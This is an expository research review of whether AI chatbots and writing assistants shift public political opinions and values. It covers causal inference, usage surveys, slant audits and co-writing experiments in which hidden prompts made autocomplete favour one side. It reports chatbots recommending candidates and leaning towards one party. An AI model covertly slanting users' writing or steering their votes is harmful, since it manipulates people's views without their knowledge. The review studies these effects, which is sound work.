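# Measuring AI influence on population-level values and political opinions

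## What would count as AI changing a population's values or opinions?

Experiments can test fairly directly whether AI software that people use every day changes their political beliefs. Finding out whether the change is ever big enough to show up across a whole country is much harder, because researchers can't observe the same country both with and without the software.

Three kinds of software appear in this research. Two of them use language models, AI systems that learn from large amounts of text and produce text on request. A writing assistant uses a language model to suggest words or sentences while a person writes. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) built one for an experiment in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users’ Views*. When the writer paused, a grey continuation of the text appeared about a second and a half later, and the writer could accept it word by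 word with the tab key. Hidden instructions made the suggestions favour one side of a debate. The researchers call this kind of influence latent persuasion, and it works by making one thing easier to say than another. They point out that a model can lean one way without anybody intending it.

A chatbot is a language model that people use through conversation. It can influence a user just by answering a question, because any answer includes some facts and leaves out others. It can also argue for a position if someone instructs it to. A recommender system selects and orders the posts, videos or articles that a user sees. It influences the user through what it shows and leaves out, and doesn't need to write anything itself.

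### Opinions and values

An opinion (or attitude) is a person's stated position on a particular issue, candidate or policy. A value is a broad, fairly stable priority, such as security or equality, that guides many opinions. In *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations*, Schwartz (2023) says people rank their values by importance. Plenty of people value both tradition and independence but differ in which they put first when the two conflict. In Schwartz's example, people who go to church may be expressing tradition, conformity, security and benevolence, and putting these ahead of pleasure, self-direction and excitement.

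This makes it risky to infer values from opinions. Someone who picks free speech as the country's most important goal is presumably tolerant, but could also belong to an intolerant fringe group that fears the government. Answers also change with economic conditions. Schwartz cites work on a four-item test that sorts people into "materialists", who put economic and physical security first, and "post-materialists". Replacing the item about fighting rising prices with one about creating jobs substantially changed how many people were in each group. The jobs item produced more materialists when unemployment was high, and the prices item produced more when inflation was high. So if chatbots changed millions of people's views on a tax, that would be a change of opinion. Calling it a change of values would require evidence across many issues, or from questions about the priorities themselves.

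A borderline case is when the values someone considers during one decision shift, but their longer-term ranking of values stays the same. In *Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026), 200 US adults gave advice on other people's dilemmas. Those who discussed one dilemma with a chatbot put more weight on personal interests immediately afterwards than those who had only read a fixed AI-written text. One task later, the researchers could no longer detect the difference. The chatbot affected a judgment, but it would be a stretch to call that a change in what those people value.

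### What people say, believe and do

People often answer the same survey question differently at different times. In *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*, Zaller and Feldman (1992) report that when people were asked the same political questions twice, six months apart, only 45% to 55% gave the same answer both times. About 30% would have done so by chance. They argue that most people have a mix of partly conflicting considerations rather than a finished opinion, and answer from whichever ones come to mind. In a Cold War experiment they describe, 37% of respondents would let communist reporters into the United States, but the figure was 73% among people who had first considered whether Russia should admit American reporters.

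On this theory, a survey taken minutes after a chatbot conversation may mostly reflect arguments that are still fresh in people's minds. The result is still informative, because if people talk to the same chatbot every day, the same considerations may stay fresh for years.

People also hide what they think. *When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias* (Blair, Coppock and Moor, 2020) uses "sensitivity bias" to mean the distortion when respondents withhold the truth because they fear judgment or punishment. The economist Timur Kuran, quoted in Econlib's *The Prevalence of Preference Falsification*, distinguishes the private preference a person would express without social pressure from the public preference the person actually conveys. AI-written posts that made a view look popular could in principle lead more people to profess it even if no more people believed it.

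Behaviour is a separate outcome from attitudes. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments in which chatbots tried to get UK adults to sign real petitions. In the second, a conversation raised signing by 19.7 percentage points, but support for the petition rose by only 0.15 of a standard deviation (a unit explained below). The versions of the chatbot that changed attitudes most were not the ones that increased signing most. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 in one experiment and 0.18 in the other, neither distinguishable from zero. However, the experiments compared only 15 and 8 versions, so they could easily have missed a moderate relationship. Attitudes shifted mainly among people who had not supported the petition, while signing rose mainly among people who already did.

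AI can still change both attitudes and actions. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared AI with professional canvassers from a fundraising firm, and the AI was better both at changing attitudes and at getting people to give real money to charity. But the petition results are a good reason not to treat a survey answer as a measure of what someone will do.

### A still average can hide a change

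Suppose five people rate a policy from 0 (strongly against) to 100 (strongly for), and then one of two things happens.

| | Ratings | Average | Average distance from the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 30, 40, 50, 60, 70 | 50 | 12 |
| If they converge | 45, 48, 50, 52, 55 | 50 | 2.8 |
| If they polarise | 10, 20, 50, 80, 90 | 50 | 28 |

A poll that reported only the average would show no change in either case. The last column measures spread. *Disambiguation of social polarization concepts and measures* (Bramson, Grim and colleagues, 2016) separates nine senses of "polarisation" and uses a rescaled version of this measure for one of them, dispersion. AI could plausibly narrow the spread, if chatbots gave everybody the same middle-of-the-road answer, or widen it, if they agreed with whatever each user already thought.

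In *Have American's Social Attitudes Become More Polarized?*, DiMaggio, Evans and Bryson (1996) measure polarisation not only by the spread of opinion on a single question, but also by how far people cluster into separate camps, how closely opinions on different issues go together, and how closely opinions line up with group identities. They imagine a public in which everyone takes an extreme position on every issue but picks the side by flipping a coin. Opinion on each question would look as polarised as it could be, but there would be no lasting camps, because knowing someone's view on abortion wouldn't help you predict their view on crime.

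People's values can also shift in the same direction without converging. Rahman and colleagues found a shift in a common direction among the chatbot users they studied but detected no convergence on a common ranking of values.

### Causes, experiments and trends

To say that a chatbot changed someone's opinion is to compare what happened with what would have happened without the chatbot. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, puts this in symbols. For a person $u$, let $Y_t(u)$ be the opinion that $u$ would report after the exposure (the treatment) and $Y_c(u)$ the opinion that $u$ would report without it (the control). The causal effect on that person is

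$$Y_t(u) - Y_c(u).$$

Nobody can ever observe both terms for the same person, which Holland calls the fundamental problem of causal inference. The way round it is to give up on individuals and estimate an average over a population:

$$T = E(Y_t) - E(Y_c).$$

Here $E$ means the average over everybody. Some people supply information about the first term and others about the second.

This works only if the two groups are comparable, so experimenters randomly assign who talks to the chatbot. The groups then match on average in age, party, interest in politics and even traits nobody measured. Any later gap between them estimates the chatbot's effect, which researchers call the treatment effect, though chance differences between the groups can still skew the estimate. Comparing people who chose to use a chatbot with people who didn't is less reliable, because their political opinions may have differed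 from the start.

However, an average can hide effects on individuals. The textbook *Causal Inference* (2024) describes a made-up family of 20 in which a heart transplant kills six members who would otherwise have lived and saves six who would otherwise have died. The average effect is zero, although the treatment changed whether 12 of the 20 survived.

Comparing opinion before and after exposure to AI gives the right answer only if opinion would have stayed the same without the exposure. In Holland's example, if you flick a switch and a light comes on, you can reasonably credit the switch, unless the light was already flickering by itself. Elections, prices and wars constantly move national opinion, so a shift that follows the spread of chatbots might have happened anyway. Stable opinion doesn't rule out an effect either, because AI could have pushed opinion one way while something else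 pushed it back.

Effects on a whole country are also harder to define because people influence one another. The standard definition of a causal effect assumes that one person's treatment doesn't affect anyone else's outcome. *Causal Inference* calls a violation of this assumption interference, which is routine for opinions. For example, someone writes a post with a slanted assistant, and a neighbour who has never used the assistant reads it. Effects on people like the neighbour are called spillovers. An experiment that compares users with non-users can miss these spillovers, or understate the total effect if the non-users' opinions have also shifted.

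### How to read the size of an effect

Studies report effects in several units. Points on a 100-point scale measure how far the average answer moved, while percentage points measure a change in the share of people who give some answer. In the survey that followed Jakesch and colleagues' writing task, 35% of the control group said that social media was good for society, compared with 45% of those whose assistant had favoured social media. This is a rise of 10 percentage points. It can also be reported as a rise of about 29 percent, which sounds larger but describes the same difference. The average can rise without any change in the share of supporters, for example if an opponent of a policy moves from 20 to 40 on the scale but still opposes it.

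A standardised effect, which studies often write as $d$, divides a difference by the standard deviation, roughly the typical distance of an answer from the average. Jakesch and colleagues scored what people wrote from −1 (social media is bad for society) to 1 (it is good). The assistant shifted the average by about 0.29, and the standard deviation was 0.58, so

$$d = \frac{0.29}{0.58} = 0.5.$$

Multiplying by 50 converts the original two-unit scale to a 100-point scale. The shift becomes 14.5 points and the standard deviation 29 points, so the shift is still 0.5 standard deviations.

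That conversion lets one compare results from different questionnaires. The 10-point gap in the later survey corresponds to a $d$ of 0.22, so the assistant's effect on what people wrote was more than twice its effect on what they said they thought. However, the divisor depends on who took part, so the same raw shift produces a larger $d$ in a group whose members mostly agreed to begin with.

### From an experiment to a country

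Someone who claims that AI has moved a whole population's average opinion needs five things to be true.

1. People meet the output of AI systems, either directly or through text that others produced with them.
2. The output has a net direction, after one adds up all the different systems and all the different answers.
3. It moves the people who meet it.
4. The movement lasts.
5. Nothing elsewhere cancels it.

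A randomised experiment mainly provides evidence on the third item, and on the fourth if the researchers follow up with participants later. Experimenters usually fix the first two themselves, by paying people to take part and choosing the slant. Hackenburg and colleagues think that getting people to engage may be the main obstacle for AI that aims to change behaviour, and they doubt that their conversations would scale easily outside a paid survey.

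The second item could fail if different assistants push opinion in opposite directions. Jakesch and colleagues tested a second assistant that criticised social media, and it moved survey answers the other way by a $d$ of 0.19. If half a country used each assistant and both effects held up, the national average would barely move. The two halves would end up further apart, so a claim about polarisation might be true even though the claim about the average would be false. The fifth item can fail if rival campaigns use their own chatbots or if friends argue back. Putting numbers on all five items gives a rough estimate of a national shift.

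A shift in a population's values or opinions is not necessarily bad. Learning a true fact changes opinions, and it should. In the petition experiments, the versions of the chatbot that moved attitudes most were also the ones from which participants said they had learned most, with correlations of 0.87 and 0.85, although participants may have felt informed without being so. Rahman and colleagues also cite earlier work in which long conversations with language models durably weakened people's belief in conspiracy theories, which few would count as damage. A standardised effect of 0.5 doesn't show whether the claims behind it were true, so anyone who wants to call the effect harmful has to check those claims.

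## How many people consult AI about politics, and which way do the answers lean?

About half of US adults use chatbots, but far fewer report using them for politics. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a February 2026 survey of 5,119 adults by the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation. Roughly a quarter used chatbots every day, and 13% used them to get news. *Americans are increasingly using AI bots* (Guskin and Schreier, 2026) puts total use at 49%, up from 33% in 2024. The 49% and 33% figures aren't strictly comparable, because before 2026 Pew asked only people who had heard at least a little about chatbots, and asked whether they had ever used one.

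### What people report

Pew Research Center's *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (2026) surveyed 5,273 adults two to three weeks before the US midterms of 3 November. Only 8% were using chatbots to find information about the 2026 elections (11% of adults under 50 and 4% of those 50 and older). Of that 8%, 76% had looked up where candidates stood on the issues, 71% had checked claims they had come across elsewhere, and 40% had wanted suggestions about how to vote. Those who wanted voting suggestions made up about 3% of all adults.

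Other polls give higher numbers. Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026) found in April that roughly 56% of adults never use chatbots to learn about politics, so up to 44% do at least occasionally. *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (2026) reports a May poll of 1,892 registered voters, 15% of whom planned to seek political information from chatbots. An Arabic press report, Lebanon24's *الذكاء الاصطناعي يدخل صناديق الاقتراع الأميركية*, describes a survey in which 25% of Americans had used chatbots to learn about candidates for Congress or governor, up from 14% two weeks earlier. Use may well have surged as voting approached, but the jump could also come from differences between the samples. The report is also a second-hand summary, so it deserves less weight than Pew's own tables.

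Much of the disagreement between estimates comes from what the surveys ask. In August 2025, Pew Research Center found that 9% of US adults got news from chatbots often or sometimes, or 25% if the 16% who did so rarely are included. About one in eight UK voters used chatbots for information around the 2024 general election, according to the AI Security Institute's *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?*.

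Counting only chatbot use misses a large source of exposure. Gottfried and colleagues found that six in ten US adults read the AI summaries that search engines put above their results. *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* concludes that far more voters are likely to come across AI election information through Google Search than to seek it from a chatbot. Someone who looks up a candidate and reads only the summary has read AI-written political text, but would tell Pew that they hadn't used a chatbot for the election.

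### What the logs record

Companies that run chatbots can count conversations directly instead of relying on users' memory. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) describes an analysis of 250,000 conversations with its chatbot Claude. Financial Express' *Claude will answer ‘Where do I vote?’ and deliver election results* (2026) dates the sample to 21–27 September. About 5.75% of US conversations touched on politics, public policy or social issues, and 0.51% were about elections or voting. Users asked Claude whom or what to vote for in about 0.01% of conversations, or one in 10,000.

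This is mostly consistent with the polls, in which 3% of adults wanted voting suggestions, because polls count people and logs count conversations. Pew's 8% of adults is about 16% of chatbot users. As a hypothetical example, if 100 users have 50 conversations each and 16 of those users ask about the election in two conversations each, only 32 of the 5,000 conversations, or 0.64%, are about the election. Logs also can't show whether one person asked 30 questions or 30 people asked one each.

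The definition of politics matters just as much. *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude* also studied US use of Claude and found that politics made up about half a percent of conversations, ranking 66th out of 189 topics. Anthropic's 5.75% is more than ten times as large because it includes any conversation related to public policy or social issues, such as coursework or dealings with a government office.

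Political use also rises around elections. In states that held primaries in May, the political share of Claude conversations rose by about 20%. On Election Day, according to Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026), about 10% of US conversations touched on politics and more than 5% were about elections or voting, roughly ten times the September share. People mostly wanted information, but they were much more likely to ask for help deciding how to vote in obscure contests, such as judicial races or ballot measures. If chatbots sway votes, these contests are a plausible place to look for the effect, because voters have few other sources to weigh against the answer.

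However, only 6% of adults use Claude, compared with 44% who use ChatGPT and 24% who use Gemini, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans report using ChatGPT far more than other chatbots*. Claude's users may not ask about the same things as other chatbot users.

### Zu's 4.30 million conversations

*Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (Zu, 2026) is the largest independent study of political use. It combined three public collections of conversations held between 2023 and 2025, and found political content in 3.9% of the conversations.

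| Collection | Where the conversations come from | Conversations | Political | Political conversations in which the user takes a position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat | Free public access to ChatGPT models, for users who agreed to release their chats | 3,176,122 | 3.3% | 8.2% |
| LMSYS-Chat | A site where people compare models | 991,075 | 3.9% | 10.6% |
| ShareChat | Chats that users made public through a share link | 129,337 | 18.7% | 27.8% |

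Zu defines politics broadly, counting any message that engages with real public power or the business of governing. This includes elections and wars, but also a complaint to an agency or a question about how a benefit works. It excludes role-play about imaginary politicians and gossip about office politics. A conversation counts as political if at least one of the user's messages does. After a loose filter removed the obviously irrelevant messages, two language models, GPT-4.1-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, followed the same written rules to label the topic of each remaining message, what the user wanted done, and any position the user expressed. Zu used GPT-4.1-mini's labels for the main results and Claude Haiku 4.5's as a check.

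Zu then compared the model's labels with those of human coders on 3,000 messages, and they agreed on 85%. The model caught 92% of the messages the coders considered political, but 23% of the messages it flagged were non-political according to the coders. The 3.9% is therefore best read as a generous estimate of how often AI conversations touch on public affairs. It doesn't measure how often people debate parties, since elections and voting made up only 4.8% of the political conversations in WildChat, or roughly 0.16% of all conversations there.

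Most of the roughly 249,000 political messages were practical requests. Of the total, 64.7% asked for information or an explanation, 13.0% asked for help with writing, and 11.8% asked the model to process a document, for example by summarising or translating it. Only 9.4% expressed opinions or argued. A user who wants a court ruling explained isn't looking for a debate, so they may not be on guard against a slanted explanation. But a request to translate an official form leaves little room for a political slant.

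Political content was also more common in longer conversations. In WildChat, it appeared in 2.6% of conversations with one user message and 12.4% of those with eleven or more. Part of the difference arises because a longer conversation has more chances to include a political message. Zu suggests that people also work through political problems by asking follow-up questions.

None of these percentages shows how often AI users in general discuss politics, as Zu acknowledges. WildChat's users sought out a free service and agreed to have their conversations published, which would put off anyone with a private matter to discuss. LMSYS-Chat attracted people who wanted to test models, and it covers only five months of 2023. ShareChat includes only conversations that someone chose to share, and its political share is five to six times that of WildChat. WildChat supplies nearly three-quarters of the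 conversations, so the combined 3.9% depends heavily on the relative sizes of the collections.

Conversation logs can show how users respond to events. Zu compared WildChat conversations just before and just after the Associated Press called the 2024 presidential election for Donald Trump, fitting a trend line to each period and measuring the jump between them. The political share of US conversations rose by 3.9 percentage points. Among those political conversations, the share in which users took a position rose by 8.5 points, and the share with emotionally charged language rose by 6.4 points. Outside the US, neither of these two shares changed detectably. The natural explanation for users voicing stronger opinions is the election result rather than anything the chatbot did, but someone reading the logs as a record of AI's influence could easily credit the chatbot. Zu didn't analyse the chatbots'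 replies, so the study offers no evidence about their slant.

### How researchers measure slant

Slant is how far, and in which direction, an AI system's output favours one political position. A simple way to measure it is to give a chatbot the same multiple-choice questions that pollsters give people, repeat each one many times, and score the answers from left to right. But few users ask a chatbot to choose from a list of answers. A model that picks "agree" when it has to choose an option might have set out both sides if it could answer freely. Refusals get no score, even though a model that refuses might still lean when it summarises the news.

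Researchers can also compare a chatbot's answers with those of a surveyed population, and the slant they find depends on what they treat as neutral. Suppose 70% of a country supports a policy, and a chatbot endorses it half the time. Researchers will find no slant if they treat an even split as neutral, but a 20-point slant against the policy if they treat public opinion as neutral. If the chatbot endorses the policy every time, it sides with the majority but leaves out the views of the other 30%. The same answers could also look left-wing compared with one country's voters and right-wing compared with another's.

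Rating open-ended answers comes closer to ordinary use. CITP Blog's *After the election, ChatGPT will (sometimes) tell you who you should have* (2026) reports preliminary results from an audit by Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy. The researchers recruited ChatGPT users in five states with close Senate races, 160 before the midterms and 167 about a week after. Each participant installed a browser extension that sent political questions through their own account, twice with ChatGPT's memory of past conversations on and twice with it off. Because ChatGPT's wording varies each time, asking twice in each setting let the researchers separate the effect of memory from random variation. Two language models from different companies then rated each answer from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side). If both models share a slant, they may rate answers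 with that slant as neutral. They may also give a nonzero score to an accurate answer about a bad week for one party.

Two studies from the same autumn differed widely on how often ChatGPT recommends a candidate when asked for voting advice. Before the election, the Princeton audit asked questions such as whom to vote for in the Texas Senate race if you care most about the cost of living, and ChatGPT explicitly recommended a candidate in 2 of 576 answers. In a study described in Asharq Al-Awsat's *دراسة أميركية*, Yale researchers had about 2,500 people who use chatbots at least weekly consult one about their state's Senate race in October. Once users had shared their political views, ChatGPT recommended a candidate in 79% of conversations and Claude in 40%, with Grok and Gemini in between. When users asked for a pick without giving their views, only Grok recommended anyone with any regularity,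 in 14% of conversations.

Both results can be right, because the Princeton researchers sent a scripted question that mentioned one priority, while the Yale participants talked freely and could describe their views at length. Some real conversations are like the Yale ones. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) describes a West Virginia voter who spent hours going through the ballot with ChatGPT. When he remarked that it had once refused to discuss politics, ChatGPT replied that it shouldn't tell him how to vote but could compare candidates by criteria he chose. He then explained that he usually votes Republican, except when the candidate is from the Make America Great Again movement. An audit that used only one-line questions would miss most of that exchange.

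The Yale study also found that 36% of participants asked for help in choosing a candidate. This figure doesn't estimate the share of the electorate that does so, because all the participants were regular chatbot users whom the researchers had told to look into an election. A recommendation also doesn't prove political slant. If a voter cares about one issue and asks which candidate is closest to their view on it, naming that candidate may be the correct answer. The researchers didn't measure whether the recommendations were accurate or leaned towards a party.

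### Which way the answers lean

In March 2026 a Financial Times analysis found that every chatbot it tested nudged users towards moderate positions, Grok towards the centre-right and the others towards the centre-left. A nudge towards the centre would pull a committed socialist rightwards and a committed nationalist leftwards, so even a chatbot that leans slightly left of centre could move some users to the right.

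The Princeton audit found that ChatGPT leaned modestly towards the Democrats. Its answers to a set of repeated news questions had an average rating of about −0.9 both before and after the election, on the scale that runs to −3. When the researchers asked the voting questions in the past tense after the election ("who should I have voted for?"), ChatGPT named a better match in 34 of 616 answers, and most of those favoured Democrats. These recommendations were equally common with memory on and off, so ChatGPT wasn't simply matching the preferences suggested by users' past chats. The researchers can't tell whether the end of the election or the change of tense made ChatGPT more likely to give a recommendation.

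Switching memory on had a subtler effect, moving answers towards the participant's own party by 0.10 of a standard deviation before the election and 0.08 after. The evidence for the later figure is weak ($p = 0.07$, meaning that chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 7% of the time). If the effect is real, Democrats and Republicans who ask the same question get slightly different answers, each a little closer to their own party's position. An audit that used only fresh accounts would miss this difference, as would an average over all users if the shifts towards each party cancelled out.

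*AI Election Policy* (Prem and Kshirsagar, 2026) compared company policies and found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all promise some form of neutrality on candidates and ballot questions, but it didn't test whether their chatbots comply. Anthropic reports in *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) that it gives each new model prompts expressing views from across the political spectrum, and scores how consistently and impartially the model engages with them. A model that defended one position at length and gave the opposing one a single sentence would score badly. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 95% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 96%.

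Those scores are good evidence that the models don't openly favour users from one side. They are weaker evidence about how a model answers people who express no view, who are the great majority in Zu's data. A chatbot could write equally good essays for and against a tax but still lead with the facts one party prefers when someone asks what the tax does. A company that tests its own product also has an interest in a high score, although Anthropic has published its method and data so that others can repeat the test.

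### From slanted answers to changed minds

A political lean in AI answers doesn't show that anyone's opinion changed. In the Princeton audit, a browser extension sent the questions and recorded the answers, so the ratings didn't depend on whether participants read them. Outside an audit, a reader may already agree with a slanted answer, may notice the slant and discount it, or may only want a fact such as the date of the election.

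Even if slanted answers persuade people, different products may push them in different directions. In Pew's figures, 44% of US adults use ChatGPT and 8% use Grok. Suppose ChatGPT moved its users to the left, Grok moved its users to the right, and both groups asked about politics equally often. Grok would then have to move each user 5.5 times as far as ChatGPT did for the effects to cancel out in the national average. But nobody has shown that the two groups ask equally often. Many people also use more than one chatbot, and Pew's shares include anyone who ever uses a product, so someone who uses it twice a year counts the same as a daily user.

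## Do AI writing assistants change what people think, or only what they write?

AI writing assistants can change both what people write and what they think, at least for a few minutes and when researchers have set the assistant up to favour one side. The effect on the text is larger than the effect on attitudes, which has appeared in several experiments but not all. The main studies of ordinary commercial assistants measured what people wrote but didn't check whether their opinions changed.

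### Inside a co-writing experiment

The experiment by Jakesch and colleagues set the pattern for later work. They showed 1,506 US adults a mock-up of a Reddit page with the question "Is Social Media Good for Society?" and asked for a reply of at least five sentences. They randomly assigned 507 people to write without help, 508 to write with an assistant that favoured social media, and 491 to write with one that criticised it.

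Both assistants ran on the same language model, OpenAI's GPT-3, and differed only in text that participants never saw. The software put an instruction before each draft, telling the model to explain why social media is good (or bad) for society. When a participant argued strongly for the other side, the model's suggestions supported that side instead, so the researchers inserted a second instruction just before the participant's latest sentence, asking for one more sentence on the intended side. With both instructions, 86% of the full sentences that the model suggested supported the intended view. An ordinary autocomplete tool doesn't have the second instruction, so it may be more likely to reinforce a writer's opinion than to challenge it.

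Another 500 people then judged whether each sentence in the posts argued that social media is good, bad, both or neither. In the control group, 28% of sentences argued that it is good and 38% that it is bad. Participants with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely as the control group to argue that social media is good, and those with the critical assistant were about twice as likely to argue that it is bad.

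Part of the effect on writing comes from paid participants pressing the tab key to accept suggestions and finish sooner. On the scale from −1 to 1, the assistants shifted posts by 0.38 among people who finished in under 160 seconds, but by only 0.20 among those who took four to six minutes. The smaller shift is still about a third of a standard deviation. Most participants also didn't accept text blindly. Participants wrote 63% of their sentences entirely by themselves, and about one in four accepted no suggestions.

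Participants took the attitude survey after the writing task. Its main question didn't come immediately after the task, which made it harder for them to guess what the researchers were looking for. The shifts in survey answers (0.22 and 0.19 of a standard deviation) were less than half as large as those in the writing, so much of the slant in people's posts didn't carry over to the attitudes they reported.

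The control group had no assistant, but the mere presence of suggestions can't explain the results, because the two assistants moved opinion in opposite directions. A more serious gap is that the researchers didn't ask for opinions beforehand, because they worried that people who had just stated a view would stick to it. Instead, they asked participants afterwards what they had thought before the task, and found that the assistants had shifted even these recollections, by 14% of a standard deviation. Random assignment makes the groups comparable without a baseline, but the experiment can't show which individuals changed their minds.

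### Opinions measured weeks beforehand

In *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues (2026) filled that gap and also tested why the effect occurs. They ran two experiments with 2,582 participants in total and preregistered both, filing their plans before collecting the data.

In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in education. Dolan (2026), in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, describes three groups. One wrote unaided. Another received autocomplete suggestions of about 24 words from GPT-3.5, which the researchers had instructed to favour testing. The third read a fixed list of the AI's arguments, then wrote without autocomplete. Everyone then took a survey that mixed a question about testing with unrelated ones.

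On a scale from 1 to 5, people who had used the slanted assistant ended up almost half a point closer to its position than the unaided group. Even if half the respondents chose each extreme, the standard deviation would be only about 2, so the standardised effect must be at least about 0.2. With a standard deviation of 1.25, which would be ordinary for a question like this, the effect would be nearly 0.4. The effect is at least in the same range as the 2023 result and could be considerably larger.

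In the second experiment, 1,097 people gave their opinions weeks before they wrote anything. Each then wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The assistant, now running on GPT-4, leaned liberal on some issues and conservative on others. In an example from Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, a participant typed "In my view" and the assistant continued that the death penalty should be illegal because it violates the constitutional ban on cruel and unusual punishment. Participants moved from their earlier answers towards the AI's position, while the control group didn't.

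This is stronger evidence than the first experiment alone. Jakesch and colleagues chose social media's effect on society as their topic partly because views on it weren't too entrenched, whereas many Americans have had an opinion on the death penalty for decades.

The most surprising result, reported by Dolan, is that attitudes also shifted among the roughly 30% of people given the assistant in the first experiment who accepted none of its words. These people selected themselves, so comparing them with the control group is less reliable than comparing the full groups. However, the comparison may well understate how far they moved. In the 2023 experiment, people who disagreed with the assistant accepted fewer suggestions. If the same was true here, those who accepted nothing probably started out further from the AI's position than the average person in the control group.

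### Why would writing with an assistant change an opinion?

The simplest explanation is that the suggestions contain arguments, some of which are persuasive. If that were the whole explanation, a list of the same arguments should work about as well, but Williams-Ceci and colleagues found that the list had a weaker effect. So something besides content must matter, provided that people took in the list as thoroughly as the suggestions. They may not have, because it's easier to skim a list before starting an essay than to ignore a sentence that appears at the cursor while you're wondering what to write next.

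Jakesch and colleagues give another argument against the idea that the content of the suggestions persuaded people. If it had, posts should have shifted towards the assistant's side gradually, but they were already slanted in the first sentence. This argument isn't decisive, because the assistant could make a suggestion as soon as someone paused in that sentence.

A second group of explanations attributes the shift in opinion to what people wrote. Under self-perception theory, people infer their opinions partly from what they do, so someone who has just written four sentences in favour of testing may conclude that they favour it. Under cognitive dissonance theory, people dislike a mismatch between what they wrote and what they believe, so they adjust the belief. Either theory could explain why autocomplete had more effect than a list, since autocomplete put a larger amount of slanted text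 into people's essays. Participants who accepted no suggestions seem to be a counterexample, unless the assistant changed what they wrote in some other way.

Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026), in *Reactive Writers*, found signs that AI writing assistants change what people think as well as what they write. They interviewed 19 people who had just written with a slanted assistant, playing back each session and asking what the person was thinking at each point. Many described being interrupted before they had worked out their own ideas. "I'm not in my head thinking. I'm reading," one said. Another had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media, but went along with suggestions about fake news, mental health and harassment because they "weren't wrong". The writers still felt in control because they could reject or edit anything, but they couldn't choose which ideas the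 assistant suggested.

The researchers then analysed logs of 1,291 sessions from the 2023 experiment. People with an assistant took about 31% of their text from it on average, but finished only about 7.5% sooner than people without one. Suggestions were on screen for 109 to 112 seconds of a roughly 250-second session. People apparently used the time they saved on typing to read and judge the suggestions.

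Ideas from the suggestions also appeared in text that people wrote themselves. When someone saw at least one suggestion on a topic, the odds that they wrote about it in their own words were 1.65 times as high. This would explain how someone who never accepts a suggestion could still produce a slanted essay. But the association may partly run the other way, because the model continues whatever the person has already written, and someone who starts writing about addiction will get suggestions about addiction. The researchers assigned the two assistants at random, so comparing them avoids this problem, and the essays did lean towards the topics that each assistant favoured. However, that comparison includes text that people accepted from the AI, so it doesn't isolate the effect on what they wrote themselves.

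The displacement of people's own thoughts fits well with Zaller and Feldman's theory, since an assistant that keeps raising one side's points would leave them fresh in people's minds when they take the survey. Displacement probably works together with the other mechanisms, and Williams-Ceci told Dolan that the experiments weren't designed to separate them. A follow-up survey weeks later might help separate them. If the effect comes only from fresh considerations, it should fade as people forget them, but people who now think of themselves as supporters of testing might remain supporters.

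Pay decisions show a similar pattern. University of Chicago's *Who gets hired, paid and liked* describes an experiment in which people used an AI writing assistant while evaluating a job candidate named either John or Jennifer. They offered Jennifer less money than John when the assistant's wording was neutral or stressed her warmth, but the gap largely disappeared when it stressed her analytical skill and confidence. The researchers attribute this change to the words evaluators used as they wrote, rather than to persuasion. But analytical skill is also a reason to pay someone more, so the assistant's description of Jennifer may have persuaded them.

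### Where the effect was small or absent

Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The As-If Machine*, had people write stories about their own lives under a policy failure while an AI system suggested short continuations. In one experiment with 1,007 participants, the story was about waiting 14 months for a specialist because of cuts to medical training grants. In another, with 894 participants, a cyberattack had disabled satellites. Control participants used the same system to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity. This is a better control than writing without an assistant, because both groups have one and only the subject differs.

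The satellite story raised support for protective policies by 0.67 of a standard deviation compared with unrelated writing. The science-funding story raised support by only 0.10, which was not distinguishable from zero (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.24). Participants who knew little about science funding moved by 0.21, and the rest hardly moved. The satellite experiment also used seven more sensitive attitude questions instead of the earlier two, so part of the difference may come from measurement. Still, the results suggest that an assistant has more influence where people know less. Both experiments used personal stories rather than opinion essays, so they don't directly replicate the earlier experiments.

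People can also use AI to think through an issue without it pushing their opinions in a particular direction. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026) tested AI-guided reflection before group discussions of issues such as facial recognition and work requirements for Medicaid, the US health programme for people on low incomes. Opinions moved in the same direction whether or not people had used the AI, but they converged most during discussion among those who had prepared with it.

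The positive results also come from unusual conditions. The researchers deliberately gave the assistants strong opinions, people used them for one short session, and the surveys followed soon afterwards. Dolan notes that nobody knows whether the shift lasts for weeks or whether repeated use would add to it. People might instead learn to ignore an assistant that keeps making the same point.

Participants in paid online studies may also differ from the public. In the 2023 experiment, about six in ten participants leaned liberal, and the pay was $1.50 for a task that took about six minutes. In *Divergent Paths to Depolarization* (2026), a study of AI help with political arguments, the researchers discarded 27% of completed first-session submissions after quality checks. People writing to their family or under their own name may care more about the result. Random assignment on a mock Reddit page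 also can't establish what happens when AI-assisted comments appear on the real one.

### Commercial assistants with their default settings

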